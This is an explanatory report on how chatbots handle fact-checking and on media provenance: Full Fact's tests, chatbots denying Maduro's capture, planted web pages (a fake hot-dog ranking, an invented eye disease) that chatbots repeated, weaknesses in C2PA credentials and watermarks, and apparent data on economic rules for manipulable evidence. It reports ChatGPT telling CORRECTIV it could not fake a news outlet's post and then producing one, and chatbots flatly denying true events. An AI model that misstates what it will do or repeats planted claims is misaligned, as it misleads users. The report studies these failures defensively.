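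The chatbots also rejected real footage and statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

Most of the fakes were about subjects already in the news, so the models would probably have rated the scenes as likely before being given the pictures. But Full Fact's lists of errors don't include such ratings, so they can't show that prior expectations caused the errors. The example that comes closest to showing this is a video of a Gujarati community event in Blackburn. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Handforth Parish Council meeting of December 2020, which went viral in Britain. The model seems to have matched the video to the most famous meeting of its kind, even though the video showed people together in a room,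 which should have ruled out a meeting held over Zoom.

### Answers before and after a fact-check

Full Fact also recorded mistakes that chatbots made after it published its own article on a claim. Five of the six it lists repeat an earlier mistake. The table shows those five and two earlier mistakes that do not reappear.

| Item | Models wrong before the article | Models wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
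| AI image of Earth, supposedly from NASA's Artemis II mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video of a September 2025 march, taken for one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| AI video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Grok |
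| Real footage of the 2020 market fire, called AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fake image of a moon crater with Earth behind it | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None listed |
| Glasgow fire, placed in Tel Aviv | Grok, ChatGPT | None listed |

ChatGPT was wrong about five of these items beforehand and does not appear in the later list. The pictures had not changed, so any real improvement came from information outside them. Most likely, the chatbots' searches found a published verdict from Full Fact or someone else. Published fact-checks also helped the stand-in fact-checker in the experiments with reworded claims.

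This comparison has no control group, and chatbots can change their answers from one day to the next, as Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found on a separate set of questions. To measure the effect of its articles, Full Fact would have to withhold some and see whether the answers improved anyway, which a fact-checking charity has good reason not to do.

Repeating a careful fact-checker's verdict is sensible because the source is highly reliable. But a chatbot that depends on such verdicts is least useful when a fake is new and nobody has checked it.

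The mistakes that persisted after the article was published may have occurred because the search did not find it, or because the search found it but the model relied on its own reading of the picture. The error lists don't show which. Finding the right article is probably harder for a picture than for a written claim, since the system first has to recognize which picture an article is about. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes an earlier test in which the charity ran Google image searches on screenshots from misleading videos it had already fact-checked. The AI summary failed to recognize the problem for at least ten of the clips.

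Tracing the march video to its origin would have shown, without any fact-check, that it wasn't from the May 2026 march, because a copy had been posted in September 2025. The video's content was poor evidence of its date, since both marches used the organizers' name, Unite the Kingdom, and presumably looked much alike. The chatbots either did not look for the earliest copy or did not find it.

OpenAI and Google responded to Full Fact's findings, and X did not.

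### How much of the false content comes from AI

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reports that AI-generated content now accounts for nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. AI fakes may make up a different share of all the false claims in circulation, since fact-checkers choose what to check. Roughly three quarters of the charity's workload is not AI-generated, so an AI fact-checker that tested only whether a machine had made an item would be no help with most of it.

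Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, examines the potential harm of 112 items from January 2025 to March 2026, including altered images, fabricated audio and false statements by chatbots. The researchers judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading. They found that 46 of the 112 items (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, while the other 66 had little or none.

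These are judgments of potential harm, and the researchers call the sample a snapshot, so 41% is not an estimate for AI fakes in general. Still, a verifier with limited time could reasonably spend more of it on claims that would do harm if believed.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (Dirga, 2026), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, confirms the capture and reports that Maduro pleaded not guilty in New York.

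A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, WIRED magazine asked four chatbots about it. Its staff used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity, according to WIRED's account as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT attributed the user's "confusion" to such things as "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity also denied the capture. Claude and Gemini did not, presumably because they searched the web, since no training data could have covered a raid a few hours old.

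WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. The version of ChatGPT WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, disputes this explanation. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude all advertised live web search. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT WIRED's question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was probably the same both times.

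The Tow Center blames routing, in which the system automatically decides whether a question needs a search. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so platforms don't do it every time, and they don't disclose how they decide. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer resources to it. If that is right, the question's surprising content may have helped prevent the search that would have confirmed it, though Dwyer's explanation doesn't identify what triggered the flag.

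### Ignorance and disbelief

ChatGPT had no information about the raid because it did not search the web, but that does not explain why it denied the raid. Training data that end in September 2024 contain no reports of a capture in January 2026 whether or not it happened, so the lack of reports is not evidence either way (a Bayes factor of 1). When Lead Stories searched for news of Jerome Powell's resignation and found none, that was good evidence that he had not resigned, because a current search would have turned up a real resignation. Without a search, ChatGPT should have answered that it could not tell whether the raid had happened.

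The denial must therefore have come from the model's expectations, perhaps together with training to resist false premises. A low prior was reasonable, since the United States seldom captures foreign presidents, but the question was evidence that it had happened. Suppose the model gave such a capture a probability of 1 in 10,000 in any given week, and that people are 2,000 times as likely to ask why it happened if it has than if it hasn't. The question alone would then raise the probability to about 17%. A capture would still be unlikely, but 17% is far too high for a flat denial when a search takes seconds.

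According to Perplexity's answer, such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". The Tow Center calls the answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". This is too generous, since the answer also contained the claim that no invasion had resulted in Maduro's capture.

Another test gives some evidence that a chatbot can reject a true event even after finding reports of it. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked several chatbots whether Trump had captured Maduro. Most gave accurate information. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but presented the reports as speculative and rejected the premise. This is one answer to one prompt, however, and caution about social media posts would have been justified.

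Some of the posts deserved distrust because fake pictures of the arrest were spreading. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found a watermark from Google's AI tools in some of the pictures, but noted that the White House had confirmed the operation. Showing that the pictures were fake gave no reason to doubt the capture itself.

Grok made a smaller error of the same kind in Full Fact's test when it denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. It probably relied on training data from before he took office, but Full Fact's list does not show whether it searched the web.

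### A hot-dog champion with one source

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain describes a 20-minute test of how little it takes to pass off a fabrication as fact. He published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. It cited a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked him first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones, who had agreed to be included. He gives more detail in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

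Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were giving the ranking to anyone who asked. Retraining takes longer than that, so they must have found the claim through search. dev.ua's *BBC journalist hacks ChatGPT and Gemini in 20 minutes* reports that one chatbot was not fooled.

The subject made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic show a flat line, so a single page could dominate it. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) calls such gaps in online information "data voids" and describes how Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda exploits them.

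Accurate search results and the model's training normally help protect a chatbot from a planted page, but a data void removes both. If someone plants a page placing Mount Everest in Spain, the search also returns many pages with the right location, and the model has learned that location from countless texts. For the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, there are no other pages, and the model's initial odds between any two names are about 1 to 1. Since 1 raised to any prior weight is still 1, the only page on the subject decides the answer. The model could still have assigned low odds to such contests existing at all, but this general expectation was evidently too weak to stop ChatGPT or Google's summaries from repeating the claim.

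Laplace's numbered tickets show why believing the page was a mistake. If 1,000 journalists might hold the title, and a typical web page is right nine times in ten and otherwise names someone at random, the claim is 90% likely to be true, as it was for ticket 79. But Germain would have ranked himself first whether or not he had won anything, so his page is no evidence and the probability stays at 1 in 1,000. A chatbot could have seen this just by noticing that the page's author was also its winner. The search found the most relevant page on the web, but the chatbot did not check where it came from.

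Companies use the same trick. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it relied on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Germain also found health answers that drew on a fake study a company had put online. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title with an article about a contest in Paris, and failed. Germain thinks she failed mainly because several pages already mentioned his own victory, including the BBC article that explained it was false. If so, exposing the hoax helped it persist, much as repeating a table made models prefer it in the experiments on invented sources. His explanation is a guess, though, since nobody outside the companies can see why one page outranked the other.

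Germain planted a second page about traffic officers who excel at Hula-Hooping. During the interview, the host searched Google for these officers, and Google's AI summary named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show students how text from the web gets into language models. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes it as a condition of sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, supposedly linked to computer screens. In 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team wrote about it in blog posts and in two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini were among the chatbots that treated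 it as real.

The preprints were easy to expose. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", that the university and its city do not exist, and that the acknowledgments thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The methods section states that the whole paper is made up, so anyone who read that far would have needed no other check. But a system that extracts only the passages about symptoms would miss that statement.

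The models' expectations gave some protection here, unlike in Germain's experiment. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Much has been written about sore eyes, so the chatbots had other likely diagnoses to offer, but once those were excluded, nothing contradicted the invented disease. A user who asked about bixonimania by name would presumably not have been offered the other diagnoses.

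A peer-reviewed article then cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article led the models to treat the condition as better established. But it added no independent evidence that the disease existed, just as Eberhard Jäckel added no evidence that Konrad Kujau's fakes were authentic by printing them in a scholarly edition.

It is unclear how the disease reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström meant it to reach them through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training, but she notes that the chatbots also take in current information from the internet. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would have shown whether the chatbots had learned about the disease in training. Nobody seems to have looked up the university, which would have exposed the preprints in either case.

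### Falsehoods that others have already exposed

Chatbots do better with well-known propaganda. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still in most cases. NewsGuard tracks such narratives, so published refutations of many of them were probably available to the chatbots. The result is therefore compatible with Germain's, where no refutation existed.

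A NewsGuard audit of claims in the news a year earlier had worse results. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, Perplexity repeated false claims in 47% of its answers, ChatGPT in 40%, Gemini in 17% and Claude in 10%. All the published percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 prompts per chatbot, so Gemini and Claude may have differed by only two answers. Because the two tests used different methods, the gap between their results does not measure progress.

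For Full Fact's more recent benchmark, staff questioned leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. On some of the most sensitive civic subjects, no chatbot repeated the central false claim. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current. Nobody had planted these errors, but they were plausible because the answers had once been true.

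## Signed media and watermarks: proof of origin and its failures

Some of the items that misled chatbots in Full Fact's tests were real footage with a false date or place, and the pixels alone could not show when or where it was filmed. A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of a media file's origin and edits that travels with the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica released the first consumer camera with built-in credentials in October 2023, and Adobe's software and some image generators now attach them too.

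### From the file's hash to the list of trusted signers

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard. Signing and checking it involves six steps:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string that depends on the file's bytes. Changing any of those bytes changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one.
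2. The camera writes a statement of origin, which can include the device, the time, the place and any use of AI. Together with the hash, this forms what C2PA calls a manifest. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own changes to the record.
3. The camera signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it.
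4. The camera attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the owner of the public key.
5. A separate server, the time-stamp authority, can add a second signature that records when it received the data.
6. The recipient's software, called a validator, checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and recomputes the hash to see whether it still matches.

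C2PA (2025) describes a second trust list for the time-stamp authorities. The private key is the kind of secret that Maurer's bound requires.

### What a valid signature proves

If the key is safe and every check succeeds, the recipient knows that the key holder signed this statement about this file and that nobody has since changed the parts the signature covers. The statement itself may still be false, because a signature identifies the source but doesn't make its channel more reliable. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, by the Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), says that trust in the content depends on how far the recipient trusts the signer.

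A camera that signs its photos will produce a valid credential for a photo of a staged battle. It may also sign a photo of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Sony sells a check that can help detect the photographed screen by testing whether the subject was three-dimensional, but a staged battle would pass because it is three-dimensional too. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* warns that the service does not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

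Credentials could still help a lot with false captions. If the footage of the Glasgow fire had carried a reliable record of its location, a chatbot could have rejected the claim that it showed Tel Aviv. However, the C2PA rules let signers leave parts of a file unprotected, for example so that people can remove a location for privacy. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a signed photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without detecting the change.

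### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon introduced a signing service for its Z6 III camera on August 27, 2025, mainly for media organizations and others who need a high level of trustworthiness. About a week later, a photographer named Adam Horshack reported that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. One of its shooting modes combines pictures, and the camera signed the result without checking that all of them had credentials. Horshack used an image from a second Z6 III without signing enabled. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the signed result passed an online validator.

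Nikon confirmed a problem on September 4 and suspended its Authenticity Service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) printed the notice the next day. Later that month, Horshack got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying a passenger jet. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* includes his account and an e-mail from Nikon to registered users. In the e-mail, Nikon said it would invalidate all certificates issued between the service's launch and its suspension, and that the credentials on users' pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

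Horshack had gotten the camera to sign a false statement without breaking the cryptography. The pug image's hash matched and its signature was genuine. Honest photographers lost their credentials too, because a signature doesn't show whether the photographer used the flaw.

After Nikon suspended the service, owners of cameras that already had certificates could keep signing as long as they did not connect the camera to Nikon's cloud service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Revoking the certificates should have made those signatures worthless, but the available validators did not check for revocation unless the user told them to. Horshack's fakes failed the check when he forced the validators to run it.

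Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, while PetaPixel reported the failed checks in September. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested a Z6 III fake after the revocation, one of Adobe's validators showed its signature as valid and another company's validator showed it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reports that the service was still disabled a year after the suspension. Nikon released its next firmware update for the camera in October 2026, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) do not include restoring signing.

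### When the forger owns the camera

Nikon's flaw was a programming oversight that a better camera could avoid. Other weaknesses are harder to fix because they come from the standard or from the forger having physical access to the device.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA makes the check for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons. They also found that an attacker could replace a file's timestamp without detection, because the signed data contain no reference to it. Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A verifier who treated that failure as a sign of forgery would reject an authentic image.

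They advise against relying on C2PA for now in journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The January 2026 version of the specification included some of their suggestions, but they say the April version addressed none of their concerns.

The security researcher David Buchanan attacked Google's Pixel Camera app, the implementation with the highest rating in C2PA's certification program. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image whose valid credential describes it as an unedited photograph from that app. His follow-up, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026), presents a picture of winning lottery numbers whose credential dates it to hours before the draw. The time-stamp authority had worked properly, but the trick relied on the rule that lets parts of a file go unsigned.

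Simmons's model of authentication treats the opponent as an outsider, but with a signing camera, the sender may be the opponent. A forger who buys the camera also has the chip that holds its private key, and can try to extract the key or, like Horshack, get the camera to sign a picture it shouldn't.

Young and colleagues similarly conclude that conventional offline cameras can't support high-confidence results. They are more optimistic about files that a company creates and signs in its own data center, where a forger has no physical access to the key. This arrangement suits an AI company that labels its own output. A news agency could also sign its published photographs on a secure server. But the pictures that most need checking often come from a stranger's phone, and signing them on a server later would show only that someone had submitted them.

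### What a missing credential means

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a credential as evidence when present and "silent when absent". This is a good rule while few files have one, but it will become a bad one if most do. Let c be the share of authentic files that carry a credential when they reach the verifier, and assume that forgeries never carry one. An authentic file then lacks a credential with probability 1 − c, and a forgery lacks one with probability 1, so

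Bayes factor of a missing credential = (1 − c) ÷ 1 = 1 − c

The table shows how far a missing credential lowers the probability that a file is authentic if it was 80% beforehand.

| Authentic files with a credential | Bayes factor of its absence | Probability of authenticity afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 0.998 | 80% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 29% |

The first row is close to the current situation on the web. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, checks web images for C2PA manifests. Its *C2PA content credentials* reports manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) in mid-2026. The share was 0.09% in May, but with so few manifests the increase could come from one or two websites. Some of these manifests may fail validation, so the share of images with a valid credential could be lower.

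This figure understates how many credentials cameras and software produce, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip them out. If 90% of cameras signed every picture but nine in ten of those credentials were lost before reaching the verifier, c would be only 9%, and the absence of a credential would have a Bayes factor of 0.91. For a fact-checker who works from social media, a change in how platforms handle uploads could therefore matter more than a new generation of cameras.

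The right value of c also depends on the supposed source. If an agency signs 98% of the photographs on its own website, a picture there without a credential has a Bayes factor of 0.02 and is worth checking with the agency by phone. But even if 90% of all authentic files had credentials, perhaps only 10% of authentic recordings of atrocities filmed on old phones would, and the correct factor for those recordings would be 0.9. A verifier that used the overall factor of 0.1 would reject many true recordings from people who can't afford a new device. Young and colleagues raise this danger themselves, and expect people to grow more skeptical of files without credentials as credentials become common.

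Horshack and Buchanan showed that forgeries can carry credentials, which affects how to read a credential that is present more than one that is missing. If 5% of authentic files and 0.1% of forgeries have a valid credential, its presence has a Bayes factor of 50 in favor of authenticity. If authentic files have them at the web's current rate of 0.22%, the factor falls to 2.2. If 10% of forgers learned to attach credentials while only 5% of authentic files had them, a credential would count slightly against a picture. Horshack and Buchanan's forged credentials were demonstrations, so the real share among forgeries is probably much lower, but it could rise quickly if someone made the method easy to use.

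### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive an upload that strips out a credential. The hidden mark that exposed the fake Uber Eats badge came from Google, whose watermarking system is called SynthID.

One way to watermark text is to use a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves as a language model writes, and have the model slightly favor one half. Unmarked writing should contain favored words about half the time. If 130 words in a 200-word passage are favored, the probability of that happening by chance is less than 1 in 50,000. If 13 words in a 20-word passage are favored, the proportion is the same but the probability is about 13%, which is far too high for an accusation. SynthID's method for text is more elaborate but also relies on a statistical bias in word choice. For pictures, software slightly changes the pixels,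 and a detector looks for the resulting pattern.

Young and colleagues write that every method of watermarking text is vulnerable to paraphrasing, and that detection gets worse on short passages. Watermarks in images and audio are harder to remove, but they don't withstand a determined attacker. Young and colleagues cite research that removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and a study in which AI image editing broke watermarks designed to survive ordinary distortions. A novice can easily remove visible watermarks.

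A public detector can also help the forger, who can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

A positive watermark result means that someone probably used a particular company's AI tool on at least part of the file, but the scene may still be real. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to an authentic photograph. The tool correctly marks the file as AI-modified, and a careless platform then labels a real event as synthetic. A forger could also add a false watermark to an authentic picture. Developers can make chance false alarms rare by requiring a stronger pattern, but the detector then misses more marked files, and the change does not prevent either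 attack.

A negative result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The file may come from a tool that adds no mark, or from one whose mark this detector can't read, or someone may have removed the mark. Many fakes involve no AI at all. Suppose that a quarter of fakes are AI-made, close to the share of AI content in Full Fact's work, and that a detector finds a mark on 40% of those. It then flags 10% of all fakes. If it also flags 0.1% of authentic pictures, the results have these Bayes factors for authenticity:

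| Result | Calculation | Bayes factor | Probability of authenticity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | 0.001 ÷ 0.10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| No watermark found | 0.999 ÷ 0.90 | 1.11 | 53% |

These figures depend on few authentic pictures having a watermark. If people routinely touched up their photographs with AI tools, and 5% of authentic pictures had a watermark as a result, finding one would have a Bayes factor of only 0.5. The verifier would then need to know which part of the picture the tool had changed, which a simple watermark does not record.

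A watermark can help a verifier recover a credential that a platform has stripped out, because it can contain an identification number that points to a stored copy of the manifest. If the file's hash still matches the manifest, Young and colleagues count the result as high-confidence. If the platform has resized the picture, the hash won't match, and the recovered manifest is only a lead. A person can still compare the two versions by eye, which would be useful in a newsroom.

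A file's signed credential and its watermark can also conflict. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a credential claiming human authorship can be cryptographically valid even when an AI model generated the pixels. If the file also carries an AI company's watermark, a validator that reads only the credential will miss the conflict. The watermark is often the better evidence, because a forger may have written the credential's claim but had no wish to add the watermark. It is not conclusive, since it could also come from an AI tool that an honest photographer used to remove some dust.

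### Fake posts from real news outlets

A forger may be able to spread a false report with only a picture of a trusted outlet reporting it, without a picture of the event itself. In August 2026, CORRECTIV, a German newsroom with a fact-checking team, tested whether chatbots would make such pictures. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI for images imitating news outlets' social media posts, using eight invented claims, including election fraud and the German chancellor's resignation.

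Three of the four chatbots complied at least in part with requests for fake news images, according to PCWPlus' *Egyetlen AI chatboton kívül egyiknek sincs különösebb problémája az álhírgyártással*. ChatGPT made the most fakes and the most convincing ones. In one case it said it could not help present an unfounded claim as a real outlet's news, then produced the image anyway. Gemini imitated The New York Times and the BBC, among others. Copilot put a visible AI label on everything it made. Meta AI produced only one image and left out the false claim.

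ChatGPT copied the style of the German news program Tagesschau, the tabloid Bild and CORRECTIV itself, but not that of the BBC or The New York Times. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI did not explain the difference, saying only that it keeps improving its safeguards and that its policies forbid deception. Schäfer adds in *Fake News* that fairly simple methods sometimes got around the chatbots' protections. The test, which used eight claims and four chatbots, is too small to establish how often each chatbot would comply, and the companies may have changed their filters since.

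Once anyone can copy an outlet's layout in seconds, the right colors and typeface are about as likely in a fake screenshot of a post as in a real one, so their Bayes factor is close to 1. A missing credential doesn't help either, because screenshots of real posts normally have none. Copilot's label would expose fakes made with it, but a forger could crop the label out.

A far better test is to look for the report on the outlet's own website or account, much as Lead Stories checked the Federal Reserve's website for news of Powell's resignation. An AI fact-checker with web access can do this without new technology.

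### Marking rules in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it, as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Notebookcheck. They also require people who use AI systems to publish deepfakes to tell their audience visibly. The lack of a visible label on ChatGPT's fake Tagesschau posts does not by itself show that OpenAI broke the rules, since the provider's duty is to add a machine-readable mark.

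California's AI Transparency Act goes further into how files travel. These were its main dates in January 2026, when Young and colleagues described the law and lawmakers were still amending it:

| Start | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible one, and publish a detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Keep standard provenance data where feasible, and show users whether it indicates AI or a camera |
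| January 2027 | Sites that host AI models | Not knowingly offer models that leave out the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Give users the option of recording provenance data |

The duty on platforms could do the most to change how much a fact-checker can infer from a missing credential, because it would stop many credentials from being lost during uploads. The duty on camera makers will probably work more slowly, because it covers only newly produced devices and their owners can leave the option off.

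Neither law can force a forger to mark a fake. A forger who has a copy of an older model that adds no marks can keep using it, and a picture edited by hand has no AI output to mark. California also requires the marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as feasible, a standard that Young and colleagues consider beyond current technology. The public detection tools that the law requires could make removal easier.

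Young and colleagues also worry about the wording of the platforms' duty, which covers any provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard. That could include the unsigned metadata that cameras have written into photos for decades. A platform might then display a photo's date and place as evidence of its origin, although anyone can change both with free software.

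## How much weight to give evidence that a forger can shape

A verifier who checks thousands of claims in the same way is following a rule that forgers can learn. If the rule favors claims with a feature that forgers can add, more future fakes will have that feature. The verifier needs a rule that still works after forgers have adjusted to it. Economists have studied this problem for search engines, emissions tests and courts.

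### A shopping site that holds back on purpose

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a designer and an agent. The designer could be a shopping site that wants to score products by quality, and the agent a seller who can buy fake reviews. They move in this order:

1. The site announces β, the weight it will give to a product's average rating.
2. The seller sees the rule and decides how much to inflate the rating. The site then observes x = η + mβγ, where η is the rating from genuine users, γ is the seller's ability or willingness to cheat, and m is how easy ratings are to manipulate in general.
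3. The site scores the product at βx plus a constant. Its loss is the squared difference between the score and η.

Sellers inflate more when ratings count for more, which is why β appears in the formula for x. The site could subtract the inflation if it were the same for every seller, but sellers differ in γ. A high rating may therefore come from a good product or an unscrupulous seller, and a larger β makes the two harder to tell apart.

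For example, suppose η and γ vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and m is 1. If the constant corrects for average inflation, the expected loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the loss from underusing the ratings, and the second is the loss from fake reviews.

| Weight β | How the site might arrive at it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores ratings | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | It commits in advance to the best weight | 0.29 |
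| 0.68 | It keeps re-estimating the weight from new data until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 1 | It assumes that nobody cheats | 1.00 |

At a weight of 0.68, the site makes the best use of the ratings it receives. Small departures from that weight do little harm, and lowering it reduces the number of fake reviews, so the site does better at 0.59.

It also has to keep the weight at 0.59 rather than raise it again. The ratings are cleaner at that weight, and the best weight for them would be 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would lower the loss to 0.26, but only until sellers learned the new weight and cheated more, which would raise the loss to about 0.37.

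The benefit of commitment is modest here. Most of the improvement over the naive weight of 1 comes from re-estimating the weight on manipulated data, which is standard statistical practice. When quality and cheating ability are unrelated, as in this example, the best committed weight is at least 79% of the re-estimated one. The model therefore supports a small extra discount on evidence that people can manipulate, but not ignoring it.

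Discounting evidence also helps only if the people who supply it respond to this particular evaluator. Frankel and Kartik expect a bank with many competitors to use credit data in whatever way looks best after the fact, because being the only bank to discount the data would put it at a disadvantage. A small fact-checking site is probably in a similar position, since few forgers would change their methods because of it. A company whose chatbot checks claims for hundreds of millions of people is more like Google, whose ranking rules change how people build websites.

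When there are several kinds of data, Frankel and Kartik suggest discounting most heavily the kinds that are easiest to manipulate. For a leaked letter, those would be its tone and its agreement with published facts. The sender can change both in minutes, but can't easily change the files of the office that supposedly wrote the letter.

The analysis covers only rules that are linear in the data, and its result can reverse if the designer values the ability to game the rule. A college, for example, may want students who are good at preparing for tests, whereas a fact-checker has no reason to reward skill at forgery.

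### The Bayesian objection

Committing to underuse evidence seems to conflict with a well-known theorem. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). This is because someone who has looked at the evidence can still make the choice they would have made without it, and will change that choice only if another one now has a better expected result. Wheeler describes the lore around this principle, which holds that apparent exceptions always involve a hidden cost of learning.

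However, Pruss (2026) points out that Good's theorem requires that the payoffs not depend on whether the agent performs the experiment. For example, starting a car may provide useful information, but it also burns gasoline, which could reduce the payoff of a bet that depends on how much is in the tank.

The condition holds for the shopping site once the ratings are in. Good is right in that case, since a weight of 0.74 gives a loss of 0.26 and a weight of 0.59 gives 0.29. If sellers could never react, the site should use the higher weight. Similarly, a historian judging a letter forged in 1920 should use every available clue, because the forger can't revise it. But a site known to use 0.74 receives different ratings than a site known to use 0.59, so the site's choice of weight changes the evidence.

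This is consistent with Bayesian reasoning, because choosing a rule is a decision with consequences, and a Bayesian who takes the sellers' response into account will choose 0.59. Announcing 0.59 while secretly using 0.74 would work only for a while, because anyone who can submit many versions of an item and see the results can estimate the real weight. Forgers can do this with a public chatbot.

### A pass mark above the real standard

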